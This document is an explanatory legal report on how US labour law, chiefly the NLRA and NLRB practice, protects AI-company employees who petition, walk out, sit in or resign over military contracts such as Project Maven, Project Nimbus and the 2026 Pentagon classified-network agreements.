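# AI workers who jointly refuse military work: their legal protection and their influence

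## What AI workers have refused, and where the law starts

Since 2018, engineers and researchers at companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have repeatedly objected to military use of their work. The first large dispute was at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that used AI to analyse drone footage. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Google said in 2018 it would not pursue follow-on work. Later disputes concerned cloud-computing contracts with the Israeli government and, in 2026, agreements that put commercial AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Some objectors only signed a letter. Others refused tasks, walked out, occupied offices or quit, and some of them were fired for it.

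No single US statute governs workers' refusals to do military work. A worker who refuses has to look for protection in federal and state laws written for other purposes. The main one is the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) of 1935, which protects most private-sector employees, with or without a union, when they act together over their work.

### What the Pentagon now buys

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The Pentagon's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX now includes xAI, which develops the Grok models (Office of Senator Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). Some early press reports give a lower number because they appeared before Oracle joined the list.

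The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Impact Level 6 handles secret data, and Impact Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Pentagon already had an unclassified AI platform, GenAI.mil, which more than 1.3 million of its personnel used in the first five months.

The announcement lists three areas of use: warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise operations", meaning the department's ordinary administration. This breadth can make military work harder to refuse. An engineer on Project Maven could at least identify the project and ask to leave it. An engineer who improves a general-purpose model in 2026 may contribute to both a payroll tool and a targeting system with the same week's work, and may never receive a military assignment to decline.

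### The forms of refusal

Workers have used six main forms of action, listed here roughly from the least interruption of work to the most. The exception is disclosure, which may not interrupt work at all but comes last because it takes the dispute outside the company.

1. A petition or open letter. In May 2024 Microsoft employees launched a petition asking the company to end its contracts with the Israeli government for Azure, its cloud platform, as Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026) recounts.
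2. Declining an assignment. In 2018 a group of Google cloud engineers refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts, Bloomberg reported that June.
3. A walkout. Later in 2024, two Microsoft employees organised one at the company's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, together with a vigil, speakers and a fundraiser.
4. A sit-in. Google employees held sit-ins at company offices in 2024 over cloud contracts with Israel's government, one of the cases that Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, gives of action by technology workers.
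5. Resignation. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, left on 20 October 2026 in protest at the company's military contracts, as Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported.
6. Disclosure to outsiders. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data scientist, revealed the company's own research on the harm its platform did.

Alex Turner's case is milder than Haugen's but closer to the subject of this report, since her disclosure had nothing to do with weapons. Turner, an AI safety researcher, quit Google DeepMind in 2026 and then published *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, his account of fighting the Pentagon agreement from inside the company.

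Abdalla tried to measure how common each form is by searching US newspapers for actions by Google and Microsoft workers from the late 1980s to March 2025, and found 153. Anonymous leaks to the press accounted for 33, and quiet internal protest, such as petitions and forum discussions, for another 33. Workers took the employer to court in 25 cases. Pro-Palestinian and anti-war causes together motivated 22 actions, about half as many as pay, benefits and employment status (43). The figures cover only two companies and only actions that newspapers reported, a limit that Abdalla acknowledges. They probably undercount declined assignments the most, since an engineer and a manager can settle these privately without a reporter hearing of it.

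### Punishment, influence and who is refusing

Whether the employer may punish a worker for any of these acts is a separate question from whether the refusal changes what the company or the government does. The law can fully protect a petition that achieves nothing, and a sit-in can push a company towards a different contract even if everyone who took part is fired.

Legal protection and influence are connected in practice, at least according to activists. Abdalla asked current and recent Google and Microsoft employees who had taken part in such actions to rank 37 actions by risk and by impact. The actions they ranked as riskier also tended to rank higher for impact, with a correlation of 0.58 (1 would be a perfect match). Only five people completed the whole exercise, and it recorded their beliefs, not outcomes. If they are right, the law matters to influence as well as to fairness, because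 it affects how many colleagues will dare to join the more effective actions.

Whether a refusal "worked" also depends on when one judges it. Google's engineers declined to build the air gap in 2018. According to EconoTimes, Google Cloud announced on 28 May 2025 that its air-gapped appliance was authorised for Defense Department work at Impact Level 6.

A worker's refusal also differs from a company's. In March 2026 the Trump administration cut ties with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, after the company refused to authorise Claude's use for autonomous warfare, according to NTD's *Pentagon Forges Partnership With Leading AI Companies*. Employment law had no part in that dispute because it was between a supplier and a customer, and an Anthropic engineer who agreed with the decision needed no protection from the employer. Google, by contrast, signed the agreement, which about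 600 of its employees had reportedly opposed, as Kanchwala (2026) wrote in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*. Those employees were in dispute with their own management, which had the power to dismiss them.

The military may still get the technology after either kind of refusal. The Pentagon made its May agreements after the Anthropic deal fell through, and it says it wants a range of suppliers so that it never depends on one.

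### At-will employment

Employment in the United States is at will by default, which means an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid, and the worker may leave freely too. California, where many AI companies have their main offices, has written this rule into Section 2922 of its Labor Code. The section, reproduced in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 2922* (2024), lets either side end a job that has no fixed term by giving notice.

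An engineer fired for declining a Pentagon project has to find a specific law or contract that prohibited the dismissal. The company does not have to show that the project was sound or that the refusal did any damage.

Few workers have a contract that protects them from dismissal. US companies typically negotiate individual employment agreements only with high-level staff, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). Union contracts usually allow dismissal only for cause, such as misconduct or poor performance, but few technology workers have a union. Montana is the only state that has replaced the at-will rule by statute. Its Wrongful Discharge from Employment Act requires good cause for dismissal after a probationary period.

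Courts elsewhere have made their own exceptions. NCSL lists three: a dismissal that offends public policy, a promise of job security implied by the employer's conduct, and an implied duty of good faith. The public-policy exception looks the most promising for someone who refuses military work. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), the Supreme Court of California held that an employee may sue an employer who fires them for refusing to do something illegal.

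But the Pentagon's agreements are for "lawful" use, and most objectors say that the work is wrong, dangerous, or lacking in safeguards. Few say that writing the code is a crime. *Tameny* offers little protection to an engineer who cannot name the law that an assignment would break.

That leaves statutes, of which the NLRA has the widest reach. Its Section 7 gives employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection". Lawyers call this concerted activity, and it includes more than strikes and union drives. *Concerted Activity*, a guide from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB, or the Board), which decides cases under the Act, gives as examples circulating a petition for better hours, jointly refusing to work in unsafe conditions, and going to the media about problems at work. A single employee's action can also count if they are speaking for others or trying to get a group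 to act.

So petitions, refusals and even some disclosures can fall within the Act, but it is uncertain whether protesting military work is a purpose the Act protects. The Board's examples are about hours, pay and safety, and a protest against a customer has to be connected in some way to the protesters' own interests as employees.

### How a charge travels through the Board

Under the NLRA, a worker who believes an employer has punished protected activity files a charge with one of the Board's regional offices, normally within six months, rather than suing. The agency receives 20,000 to 30,000 charges a year from workers, unions and employers. Its agents collect documents and take sworn statements, and the regional director then decides whether the charge has merit. That decision usually takes 7 to 14 weeks, according to the NLRB's *Investigate Charges*.

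That estimate predates a change in procedure, made after a 43-day government shutdown had added to an existing backlog. In December 2025, William Cowen, then the Board's acting General Counsel (its chief prosecutor), told the regions in *New Agency Wide Docketing Protocol* (Cowen, 2025) to require anyone filing a charge to submit a timeline, documents and a list of witnesses within two weeks. If they don't respond, the case can end. Most charges that pass this step then wait on a list until an investigator is free. In August, Cowen's successor reported in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (Carey, 2026) that the agency had since finished investigating 9,247 of the cases pending on 7 January, which more than halved the number awaiting a decision.

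The regional director works under the General Counsel, whom the President appoints. Under a federal rule that J. J. Keller (2025) reprints, the director must ask the General Counsel's office for advice before going ahead in some novel or complex cases. Lawyers in the Division of Advice in Washington provide that advice.

If the charge has merit and the parties do not settle, the agency issues a complaint, which here means a formal accusation against the employer. The agency's own lawyers then present the case, first at a hearing before an administrative law judge. Either side can take the judge's decision to the Board, which has five seats. The President nominates the members and the Senate confirms them. Three members often decide routine cases, while the full Board usually takes those that might change precedent, as the NLRB's *Decide Cases* describes.

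Even then the employer may not have to obey at once. A Board order gets the force of a court judgment only when a federal court of appeals enforces it. The employer can ask such a court to set the order aside, and the final appeal is to the Supreme Court. The NLRB's *Enforce Orders* reports about 65 appeals-court decisions a year, nearly 80% of them in the Board's favour.

Eleven employees of the Texas Dental Association used aliases to sign a petition against its top management. The association searched its office equipment, found a fragment of the petition on one man's computer and fired him. It also fired a manager who would not name the others. The NLRB's regional office issued a complaint, a judge ruled both dismissals illegal, and the Board agreed. The case then went to the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals, where the two sides settled. According to the NLRB's *Protected Concerted Activity*,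 the two former employees gave up their claim to reinstatement in return for $900,000.

Most charges never reach a judge because the parties settle them, the worker withdraws them or the regional director dismisses them. A worker has two weeks to appeal a dismissal to an office in Washington, and no court can review the outcome of that appeal. The General Counsel decides any appeal in which the staff propose reversing the dismissal.

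### What an advice memorandum is worth

According to the NLRB's *Memos & Research*, the Division of Advice answers in advice memoranda, which direct a regional office either to dismiss a charge or to issue a complaint. In the NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026), for instance, the Division told the Seattle office to dismiss the charge over Microsoft's firing of the two organisers of the 2024 campus protest.

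Such a memorandum is not binding law, but it indicates how the General Counsel is likely to treat similar cases, as OnLabor's *September 4, 2026* (2026) observes. An instruction to dismiss nearly ends the case for the workers who filed the charge, because they can appeal only within the same prosecutor's office. For everyone else, the memorandum is a prosecutor's opinion that no judge or Board member has endorsed, and a later General Counsel can take the opposite view. An instruction to issue a complaint settles even less, since the agency must still win the case.

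The General Counsel also cannot change the Board's precedents. In her August memorandum, Carey tells the regions to keep prosecuting under existing Board decisions, including those she wants the Board to overturn. The Board can overturn them and may soon do so. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed two nominees, one of them the Board's third Republican member. In *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*, Law360 expected the Board to begin rethinking decisions from the Biden years. The Board usually applies a new rule to cases already pending, so a worker's case may be decided under a different reading of Section 7 from the one in force at the time of the protest.

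## When a protest about customers counts as protected activity

Section 7 protects a protest if the employees act in concert and for "mutual aid or protection". They can still lose protection through their methods, for instance by publicly disparaging the employer's product without connecting the criticism to a labour dispute. Workers who object to a military customer can usually show easily that they acted together, and the argument is nearly always about whether their purpose was mutual aid or protection.

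### Acting in concert

The NLRB's *Home Depot USA, Inc. and Antonio Morales Jr* (2024) restates the Board's working definition of concerted activity, which dates from the 1980s. An employee's activity is concerted when they engage in it "with or on the authority of other employees" and not solely on their own behalf. A letter signed by several hundred employees clearly meets this definition.

An engineer who objects alone is in a weaker position. In the case that produced the definition, a driver refused to take out an unsafe truck and reported it to state authorities, and the Board held that he had acted only for himself. But a lone act can count if it is a "logical outgrowth" of an earlier group complaint. In *Mike Yurosek & Son* (1992), employees refused overtime without coordinating, and the Board protected them because a group had protested before. By that reasoning, an engineer who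 writes to a vice-president about a Pentagon contract a week after colleagues petitioned against it has probably acted in concert with them, while one who writes first and tells nobody probably has not.

The Board regards talk among workers about wages, schedules and job security as "inherently concerted", so nobody has to prove that a group was forming. The employer's choice of customers is not one of these topics. Crain (2024), in *Profit, Mission, and Protest at Work*, recounts that a federal appeals court rejected the "inherently concerted" theory in 1996, calling it potentially "limitless and nonsensical".

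### Whose interests the protest serves

To meet the "mutual aid or protection" condition, employees must be seeking better terms of employment or some other improvement in their situation as employees. The Board judges this objectively, from the demands and the circumstances, and disregards private motives. A petition that an engineer signs purely out of concern for people living under military drones can still qualify if it asks for something that would improve the signers' position at work. If the petition only asks the company to drop a customer, the signers' sincere distress does not give it a workplace purpose.

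The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastex, Inc. v. NLRB* (1978). Employees at a Texas plant wanted to hand out a union newsletter in non-working areas and outside working time. Two of the newsletter's four parts dealt with politics. In one, the union asked readers to lobby against adding to the Texas constitution the state's "right-to-work" law, which bars contracts that make union membership compulsory. In the other, it criticised a presidential veto of a federal minimum wage increase and urged workers to register to vote.

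The company argued that Section 7 covers only conditions that the employer can change. It had no control over the Texas constitution, and it already paid its workers more than the minimum wage. The Court ruled against it by seven votes to two. It held that employees keep their protection when they try to improve their lot through channels outside the company, and that they may also act in support of other companies' employees. The Board reasoned that the minimum wage mattered even to better-paid workers because it influences union-negotiated wages far above it.

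A petition does not lose legal protection merely because workers address it to Congress or the Pentagon. AI workers who lobbied for a statutory right to decline weapons work could rely on *Eastex*, since such a right would change their own terms of employment.

The Court also recognized that the link between a protest and the protesters' interests as employees can become "so attenuated" that the clause no longer covers the protest. It gave no formula for deciding when that happens. The NLRB's lawyers quoted this limit against the Microsoft protesters in July 2026.

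An August 2017 memorandum gives an example of a close enough link. Workers had joined "Day Without Immigrants" rallies in response to immigration raids on workplaces. According to Crain, the General Counsel's lawyers concluded that the Act protected them because immigration policy had a "direct nexus" to their prospects of keeping their jobs. Immigration policy is as political a subject as war, but these workers could have lost their own jobs under the policy they were protesting. A software engineer in Redmond does not usually risk a comparable loss from a cloud contract with a foreign government.

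### Products and the direction of the business

A further obstacle for protests about customers is that, since at least 1980, the Board has held that employees' attempts to influence the "ultimate direction and managerial policies" of a business fall outside Section 7. It said so in *Lutheran Social Service of Minnesota*, where it classed social workers' demands about patient care as a protest against the quality of the employer's product. In *National Dance Institute–New Mexico* (2016), it took the same view of employees who pressed their employer to respond better to the community it served.

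Health-care cases show how small the difference can be between protected and unprotected complaints. In *Summit Healthcare* (2011), the Board explained that "mutual" in the statute refers only to employees, so nurses who act together to protect patients are not covered. Yet in *Misericordia Hospital* (1979), the Board had protected complaints about staffing levels and unsanitary conditions, although these plainly affected patients too. A federal appeals court went slightly further in 1983, saying that a health-care employee who speaks only of patients' welfare is still protected if the situation relates to a working condition.

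Under these cases, engineers who complain that a targeting model is going to the Pentagon with too little testing are complaining about the product. If they complain that the delivery date forces them to work through every weekend, or that managers will blame them for failures they had no time to look for, they are complaining about their work. The same worry about the same project may lead to both complaints. The employees don't have to explain the connection to their work when they protest, but someone will have to prove it later.

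The case closest to a dispute at an AI company is the D.C. Circuit's *Ampersand Publishing, LLC v. National Labor Relations Board* (2012), because the employees were professionals who objected on grounds of professional ethics. In 2006, reporters at the *Santa Barbara News-Press* believed that the owner was interfering with the news. They demanded that the paper restore journalistic ethics by separating the news side from the business and opinion side, invite back six editors who had resigned, negotiate a contract on pay and conditions, and recognise their union. They then asked readers to pledge to cancel their subscriptions. The paper fired nine union supporters, six of them for taking part in a protest where employees hung banners from a footbridge to urge drivers on the highway below to cancel.

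The Board ruled the dismissals illegal. It reasoned that the owner's decisions threatened the reporters' autonomy, professional ethics and daily duties, which were interests they had as employees. The D.C. Circuit threw out the ruling, mainly because the First Amendment gives a publisher, not its reporters, control over what a newspaper prints. That press-freedom reasoning does not obviously apply to a cloud computing contract.

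The court also held that product quality is a matter for management, a ground from ordinary labour law that applies to any employer. This makes it harder for AI researchers to argue that helping to build weapons violates the standards of their profession. The reporters had testified similarly that the owner's policies undermined their integrity and damaged their credibility with sources. The court answered them on First Amendment grounds, so a researcher could still try the argument against a company that is not a newspaper, although the cases on product quality would count against it.

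### Protests with more than one purpose

The reporters had also asked for a contract covering wages and hours. The D.C. Circuit admitted that employees who pursue protected and unprotected goals together pose a "conundrum", and it offered no general solution. It said only that employees cannot extend the Act's protection by "tossing a wage claim in" with a bid for editorial control. The evidence strongly suggested that editorial control was the reporters' main goal. When asked what else they had wanted from a contract, one of them answered that at the time they were "really focused on" protecting themselves from ethical breaches.

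The Board's current rule is more generous to employees. It comes from older decisions, but people now usually cite the 2024 *Home Depot* case for it. Caro Linda Bo (called Antonio Morales in the decision) sold flooring at a Home Depot store in New Brighton, Minnesota, and wore "BLM", for Black Lives Matter, on their work apron. Over the same months, Bo and several colleagues complained to managers about a co-worker's racist treatment of customers and staff, and later about the vandalism of a Black History Month display. In February 2021, managers told Bo to remove the letters or stop working. Bo refused, told the district manager that six months had passed and "nothing has been done", and resigned.

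The NLRB held, by three votes to one, that the Act protected the refusal. A concerted action qualifies if one of its objectives is protected, even if other objectives predominate. Bo's letters could therefore express opposition to racism in general and still count as a protest about racism in the store. The dissenting member, Marvin Kaplan, thought a reasonable person would have connected the letters with police violence, because a Minneapolis officer had murdered George Floyd less than seven miles away.

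In a footnote that goes further than the case required, the majority wrote that an employer's failure to deal with the mistreatment of customers affects employees' interests partly because they may "reasonably feel responsible for, or otherwise implicated in, mistreatment" that they find objectionable. An engineer whose model helps to select targets could also claim to feel implicated. But that would be a long stretch from the facts of the case, in which the mistreated customers were in the employees' own store and the flooring staff had changed how they did their jobs by stepping in to serve customers of colour.

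In November 2025 the Eighth Circuit's *Home Depot U.S.A., Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2025) vacated the Board's order and sent the case back. The court called whether Section 7 protected Bo's conduct "a difficult Section 7 issue", assumed without deciding that it did, and found for the company on another ground. An employer may restrict even protected messages in "special circumstances". The court found such circumstances in the unrest around the store, which had closed twice because of protests, and in the company's wish to keep politics off its uniforms. Home Depot had also offered Bo other ways to show support, such as a diversity pin.

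The mixed-purpose rule therefore survived, though without an appeals court's approval. It has never protected every political protest by workers. In 2024, the year of the *Home Depot* decision, the Board held that employees of a Birmingham bar were unprotected when they took part in Black Lives Matter demonstrations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sides With Home Depot Over NLRB in BLM Dispute*.

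### The Microsoft memorandum

The Division of Advice applied these cases to Microsoft on 10 July 2026. From 2023, the employee who later filed the charge had regularly emailed senior leaders and posted on an internal platform about the war in Gaza. Few of these messages mentioned workplace concerns. Microsoft disciplined the employee for two comments it considered offensive, but not for the other messages.

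The May 2024 petition came from No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign that an outside organisation, No Tech for Apartheid, had launched with some employees. According to the NLRB's lawyers, the petition demanded that Microsoft end the Azure contracts and also keep Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff and their supporters safe by protecting their freedom to speak and raise money for the Palestinian cause on the company's internal systems. Microsoft took no action against the employee over the petition.

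Months later, organisers invited all employees to a walkout in Redmond to protest against the industry's support for what they called Israel's "apartheid and genocide". They also advertised it on social media. Company security told them they could not hold it on campus because they had invited outsiders, had no authorisation and had an outside sponsor. Security suggested public land nearby, but the organisers went ahead on campus with amplified sound and a large crowd. Microsoft fired two employees for breaking company policy and ignoring security's instructions.

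The NLRB's lawyers concluded that the dismissals were lawful because the protest was not for mutual aid or protection. Its aims were to make Microsoft cut ties with the Israeli government, raise awareness of conditions in Gaza and raise money for humanitarian relief. Its only connection to the workplace was one demand, about employees' safety, in a months-old petition. The invitation linked to the campaign's digital toolkit, which linked to that petition. The lawyers accepted that under *Home Depot* a single workplace objective would have been enough, but they did not think these links made employee safety an objective of the protest.

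The charging employee also argued that Microsoft's relationship with Israel could damage its reputation and thereby reduce its profits, which could in turn reduce employees' pay and benefits. The lawyers rejected this as too attenuated. They also thought it conflicted with the cases on products and managerial policy, which apply even when a business decision incidentally affects the company's finances. They had a point, since almost every decision a company makes can affect its profits and would therefore fall within Section 7 under this argument.

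Microsoft also requires its employees to take part in diversity and inclusion initiatives, but that did not make the protest protected, because nothing indicated that the protest was meant to change that requirement.

The lawyers then considered whether Microsoft had used the rule-breaking as a pretext for punishing something the Act does protect, and found too little evidence that it had. Microsoft had shown no hostility to the petition or to the employee's earlier messages, some of which were "arguably protected", and it had previously imposed discipline only for unprotected posts. The conclusion could be different if a company tolerated a petition to end a contract but started collecting disciplinary material on the signers once they asked for protection from reprisals. Its later reliance on a trespass rule would then look less convincing.

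Commentators disagree about how much the memorandum changes. Decker (2026) describes it as a departure from *Home Depot*. Labor Relations Update, a blog by lawyers at the firm Proskauer, reads it as distinguishing that case. The text supports the second reading, because the memorandum states the *Home Depot* rule and finds that the protest failed it. Because the memorandum decided the case on the protest's purpose alone, it did not have to address whether the petition was protected, or whether a protest with a real workplace aim would have lost protection by staying on campus.

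The bigger threat to employees is in a footnote, where the General Counsel, Crystal Carey, disagrees with *Home Depot* and promises to ask the Board to overturn it in a suitable case. She does not say there what rule should replace it. One possibility, from Kaplan's dissent, is to ask what a reasonable observer would think the protest was about. A petition that is nine-tenths about a war would probably fail that test. Carey's wider list of targets, issued in August, also includes precedents on "protected concerted activity", according to CDF Labor Law's *GC Carey Issues Much-Anticipated NLRB Guidance* (2026). The law firm Jackson Lewis counts seven Biden-era precedents that she has already asked the Board to change and six more that she plans to challenge. The Board now has a 3–1 Republican majority, the firm notes, but the 2024 rule remains in force until the Board changes it.

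### One petition, worded three ways

Suppose 200 engineers at an AI company sign a petition about a Pentagon contract, and the company threatens to discipline them for it.

If the petition says only "End the contract", the engineers have acted together but have asked for nothing that concerns their own employment. Under *Lutheran Social Service* and the cases that follow it, the choice of customers is a managerial decision, so the company can probably punish the engineers without violating the NLRA. Adding that the contract hurts the brand, and therefore the value of everyone's shares, would not help, because the Microsoft employee tried that argument and it failed.

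Now suppose it says, "End the contract, and let staff opt out of working on it without penalty". The opt-out concerns assignments, performance ratings and the risk of dismissal, which are all ordinary workplace matters. The company would reply that the engineers are still trying to control its product, like the reporters in *Ampersand*. But the reporters wanted to decide what the newspaper printed, whereas an opt-out leaves the company free to keep the contract and give the work to someone else. Under *Home Depot*, the engineers have a good case that the company may not punish them for signing, even if most of them care far more about ending the contract.

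Workers have the clearest workplace purpose when they petition only for staff not to be punished for speaking about the contract, because discipline is a term of employment. The speech they want to defend may itself be unprotected, as most of the Microsoft employee's posts about Gaza apparently were. Their petition can still qualify, just as employees may ask for longer holidays to which they have no legal right.

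If organisers add an opt-out clause to what they write, it has to be a real aim, and the employer will look for evidence that it was not. The engineers' case is stronger if some of them had already asked to leave the project, if the clause came up when they met management, and if they would have accepted it as a partial settlement. If nobody mentions the opt-out again after the petition goes out, the engineers look more like the reporters with their wage claim. An employer that loses before the Board can also take the case to the D.C. Circuit, where *Ampersand* is precedent.

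The clause also does not extend protection to later events. A rally the following month needs its own workplace purpose, preferably stated in the invitation and by the speakers. Nor does the clause oblige the company to agree to anything. The engineers would be protected when they ask to opt out, but this would not give them a right to stop doing the work while they wait for an answer.

### Proposals for wider protection

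The legal scholar Cynthia Estlund argued in 1992, as Crain reports, that the law's focus on conditions of employment produces anomalies, because employees are fully protected when they complain about something trivial at work but unprotected when they speak about a grave moral or social question. Estlund also criticised the reasoning in *Eastex*. To protect the newsletter, the Court had to treat its appeal to solidarity with other workers as an appeal to the readers' own financial interests. AI workers who object as a group to the office air conditioning are therefore better protected than those who object to autonomous weapons.

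Crain's own proposal keeps the requirement of a workplace interest but changes what counts as one. She argues that many companies now recruit by advertising a social mission and profit from it, because they attract more applicants, keep staff longer and get more effort from them, in some cases for lower pay. In her view, a mission that a company deliberately uses this way becomes a kind of fringe benefit or working condition. Employees who protest together when the company abandons it are defending part of what they were promised for their labour, much as they would if it cut their pensions.

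She turns to the NLRA partly because individual lawsuits seldom work. An employee could sue for breach of contract or misrepresentation, but courts are reluctant to enforce vague promises against an employer that can fire the employee at will. A broken promise about the company's mission also affects the whole workforce, so she thinks it calls for a collective remedy.

The theory fits AI companies better than most, since several of them have recruited researchers by making public commitments about safety and the ethical use of their technology. Google is one of Crain's main examples. But the theory would protect fewer people than Estlund's criticism implies. An engineer who joins a company that openly sells to the military has no broken promise to protest, and a company that expects trouble can avoid it by promising less.

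Employers reply that a mission statement describes the direction of the business, which the law leaves to them, and that they must be able to change direction as markets change. They add that an employee who dislikes the change may leave. Google made a similar argument after firing four protesters in 2019, calling their complaints purely political. Employers also claim a First Amendment right to control how they present their brand, and Crain treats this as the main legal obstacle to her proposal. The Eighth Circuit did not rule on Home Depot's free-speech argument, but it said that the employer, not the Board, decides which messages on an apron express the company's values.

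Under current law the employers have the stronger argument, and Crain accepts that Google was on "solid ground". Her stronger point is that it is unfair for a company to recruit people with a promise about how it will use their work and then tell them that the subject has nothing to do with their jobs. The Board could adopt her reading without new legislation, because the words "mutual aid or protection" are broad enough to support it, but the present majority is unlikely to do so.

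## Refusing the task, striking and bargaining

Employees with a protected purpose can still lose the NLRA's protection because of how they protest. Most of these rules come from old disputes in factories, at a telegraph company and at a television station. Broadly, employees may stop work altogether, but they may not stay on the payroll while refusing part of the job, and they may not occupy the employer's premises.

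### Walking out

The leading case on walkouts by workers without a union is *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), which Open Casebook's *Rights to refuse dangerous work and the NLRA* quotes at length. In January 1959, the furnace in a Baltimore machine shop was broken on a day when the temperature fell to 11°F (−12°C). The foreman said that if the machinists had any guts they would go home. Seven of them did, hoping to get the plant heated, and the company's president ordered them fired the same day.

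The men had complained about the cold before, but only individually, and they made no specific demand when they left. The Supreme Court held that the Act protected them anyway. With no union to represent them, they "had to speak for themselves as best they could". The Court declined to judge whether walking out was reasonable, and it held that a company rule against leaving without permission did not justify the dismissals.

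Most AI engineers are in the machinists' legal position. LeClercq (2025) reports in *Labor Strife and Peace* that non-union workers organised about 32% of the US strikes that Cornell University researchers recorded in 2022. She argues that the Board and the courts have gradually eroded these workers' protection, so that employers can now fire them for incivility almost without risk. The Board went further in September 2026, when it dropped tests that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. An engineer who swears at a vice-president during a lawful walkout now takes a bigger risk than a year ago.

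Protection also does not keep a striker's job open. In *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), telegraph operators in San Francisco went on strike and the company brought in operators from other cities. The Supreme Court said that the company could keep the replacements, but that it had broken the law by refusing to take back some strikers because they were union activists.

The NLRB's *NLRA and the Right to Strike* still distinguishes between two kinds of strikers. Employees who strike for better pay or conditions are "economic strikers". Their employer may not fire them but may replace them, and a replaced striker who offers unconditionally to return normally has to wait for a suitable vacancy. Unless they have committed serious misconduct, employees who strike against an unfair labour practice (conduct that the NLRA forbids) get their jobs back when the strike ends, even if the employer must dismiss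 their replacements.

### Refusing part of the job

In *Elk Lumber* (1950), a company moved the men who loaded its railway cars from piece rates to an hourly wage that paid them less. They kept working but slowed to a pace they thought matched the new wage. The company fired them, and the Board found the firings lawful. It reasoned that employees who reject their employer's terms may strike, but may not keep working for pay on terms they set themselves.

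The same reasoning applies to a partial strike, in which employees refuse some assigned tasks and do the rest. Most people who object to military work would naturally choose this kind of strike, since an engineer who objects only to the Pentagon project has no reason to stop working on the company's spelling checker. But an engineer who refuses only the military work has less legal protection than one who stops work entirely. The Google cloud engineers who declined to build the air gap in 2018 took this risk.

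There is a sensible argument for the rule. Strikers lose their wages, which limits how often and how long they strike, while partial strikers keep theirs unless the employer reacts. The argument is weaker for a refusal of conscience. The car loaders wanted more money for the same work, and selective refusal let them press for it while giving up little pay. An engineer who declines one project and takes on an equal amount of other work is not trying to be paid for doing less, but the Board's rule makes no exception for this kind of refusal.

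A refusal is a partial strike only if the employer has assigned the work. If a manager asks for volunteers for a defence project and nobody comes forward, the staff have not refused any work they were obliged to do.

Employees cannot avoid the rule by striking in short bursts. According to the NLRB's guidance, the Act does not protect "a plan to strike, return to work, and strike again". Two walkouts in a year are not automatically such a plan, and they are easier to defend if each responds to a separate event, such as a new assignment in March and a colleague's dismissal in October. A campaign of "no-code Fridays" until the company drops a contract would be hard to defend because the organisers would have announced a plan to strike repeatedly.

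### Sit-ins

In 1937 employees of the Fansteel Metallurgical Corporation, near Chicago, seized two of its buildings and held them for more than a week. The company had illegally refused to deal with their union and planted a spy in it. The Supreme Court nonetheless ruled in *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939) that the company could fire the occupiers, because its offences did not entitle them to take over its property.

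The Board treats only some stoppages on company premises as seizures. In *Quietflex* (2005) it listed ten factors to weigh, including how long the employees stayed, whether they were peaceful, whether they stopped others from working, whether managers gave them a chance to present their complaints, and whether they remained after their shift or after an order to leave. The employees in that case had gathered in a company car park for about twelve hours, and they lost. A group that sits in a canteen for half an hour to demand a meeting, and leaves when told to, has a much better case.

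Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, on 16 April 2024 to protest against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI. In New York they occupied a common area spanning three floors from noon until about 9:30 p.m., according to NBC Miami's *Google terminates 28 employees after multicity protests*. In Sunnyvale they entered the empty office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, wrote demands on the whiteboard and stayed for more than nine hours.

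Security asked the Sunnyvale demonstrators to move to a common area on another floor, and about ten left at once, according to a Legal Newsline report that draws on a judge's later account. Five stayed and read out their demands on a livestream. At about 3:30 p.m. security told them that they were on administrative leave and had two hours to get out. They again refused to go at seven, and police arrested them. Police also arrested four people in New York.

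Google fired 28 employees the next day. In a memo to all staff, its head of global security wrote that protesters had taken over office space, defaced property and "physically impeded the work of other Googlers". More dismissals followed, bringing the total to more than 50, according to Courthouse News' *Google employees claim they were unlawfully fired after Palestine demonstration* (2025). The organisers said that Google had fired people who took no direct part in the protest. Google replied that it had "carefully confirmed and reconfirmed" each person's involvement in disruption inside its buildings.

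On 29 April 2024 the workers filed a charge with the NLRB, seeking their jobs back. According to Claims Journal, the charge alleged that Google had dismissed or suspended about 50 people for taking part, or seeming to take part, in a peaceful protest about their own working conditions. In May 2026 the NLRB's docket page, *Google, LLC* (2024), still showed the case as open and listed no document after the charge, though such pages omit some steps. There was therefore no public sign that the agency's prosecutors had dismissed the charge or accused Google of anything.

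The Google workers have a better argument about purpose than the Microsoft organisers had, because their workplace demands were part of the protest itself, unlike the one workplace demand at Microsoft. Their campaign demanded that Google stop the harassment and silencing of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff, and address the health effects on cloud workers of knowing how their work might be used. One sign in Kurian's office read "end worker retaliation".

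The form of the protest counts against the nine who waited for the police under most of the *Quietflex* factors, since they stayed for hours, some of them in an executive's office, and ignored repeated orders to leave. The employees who left when security told them to are in a different position, as are any who only handed out leaflets or talked to security. If the case ever reaches a judge, the outcome may differ between workers.

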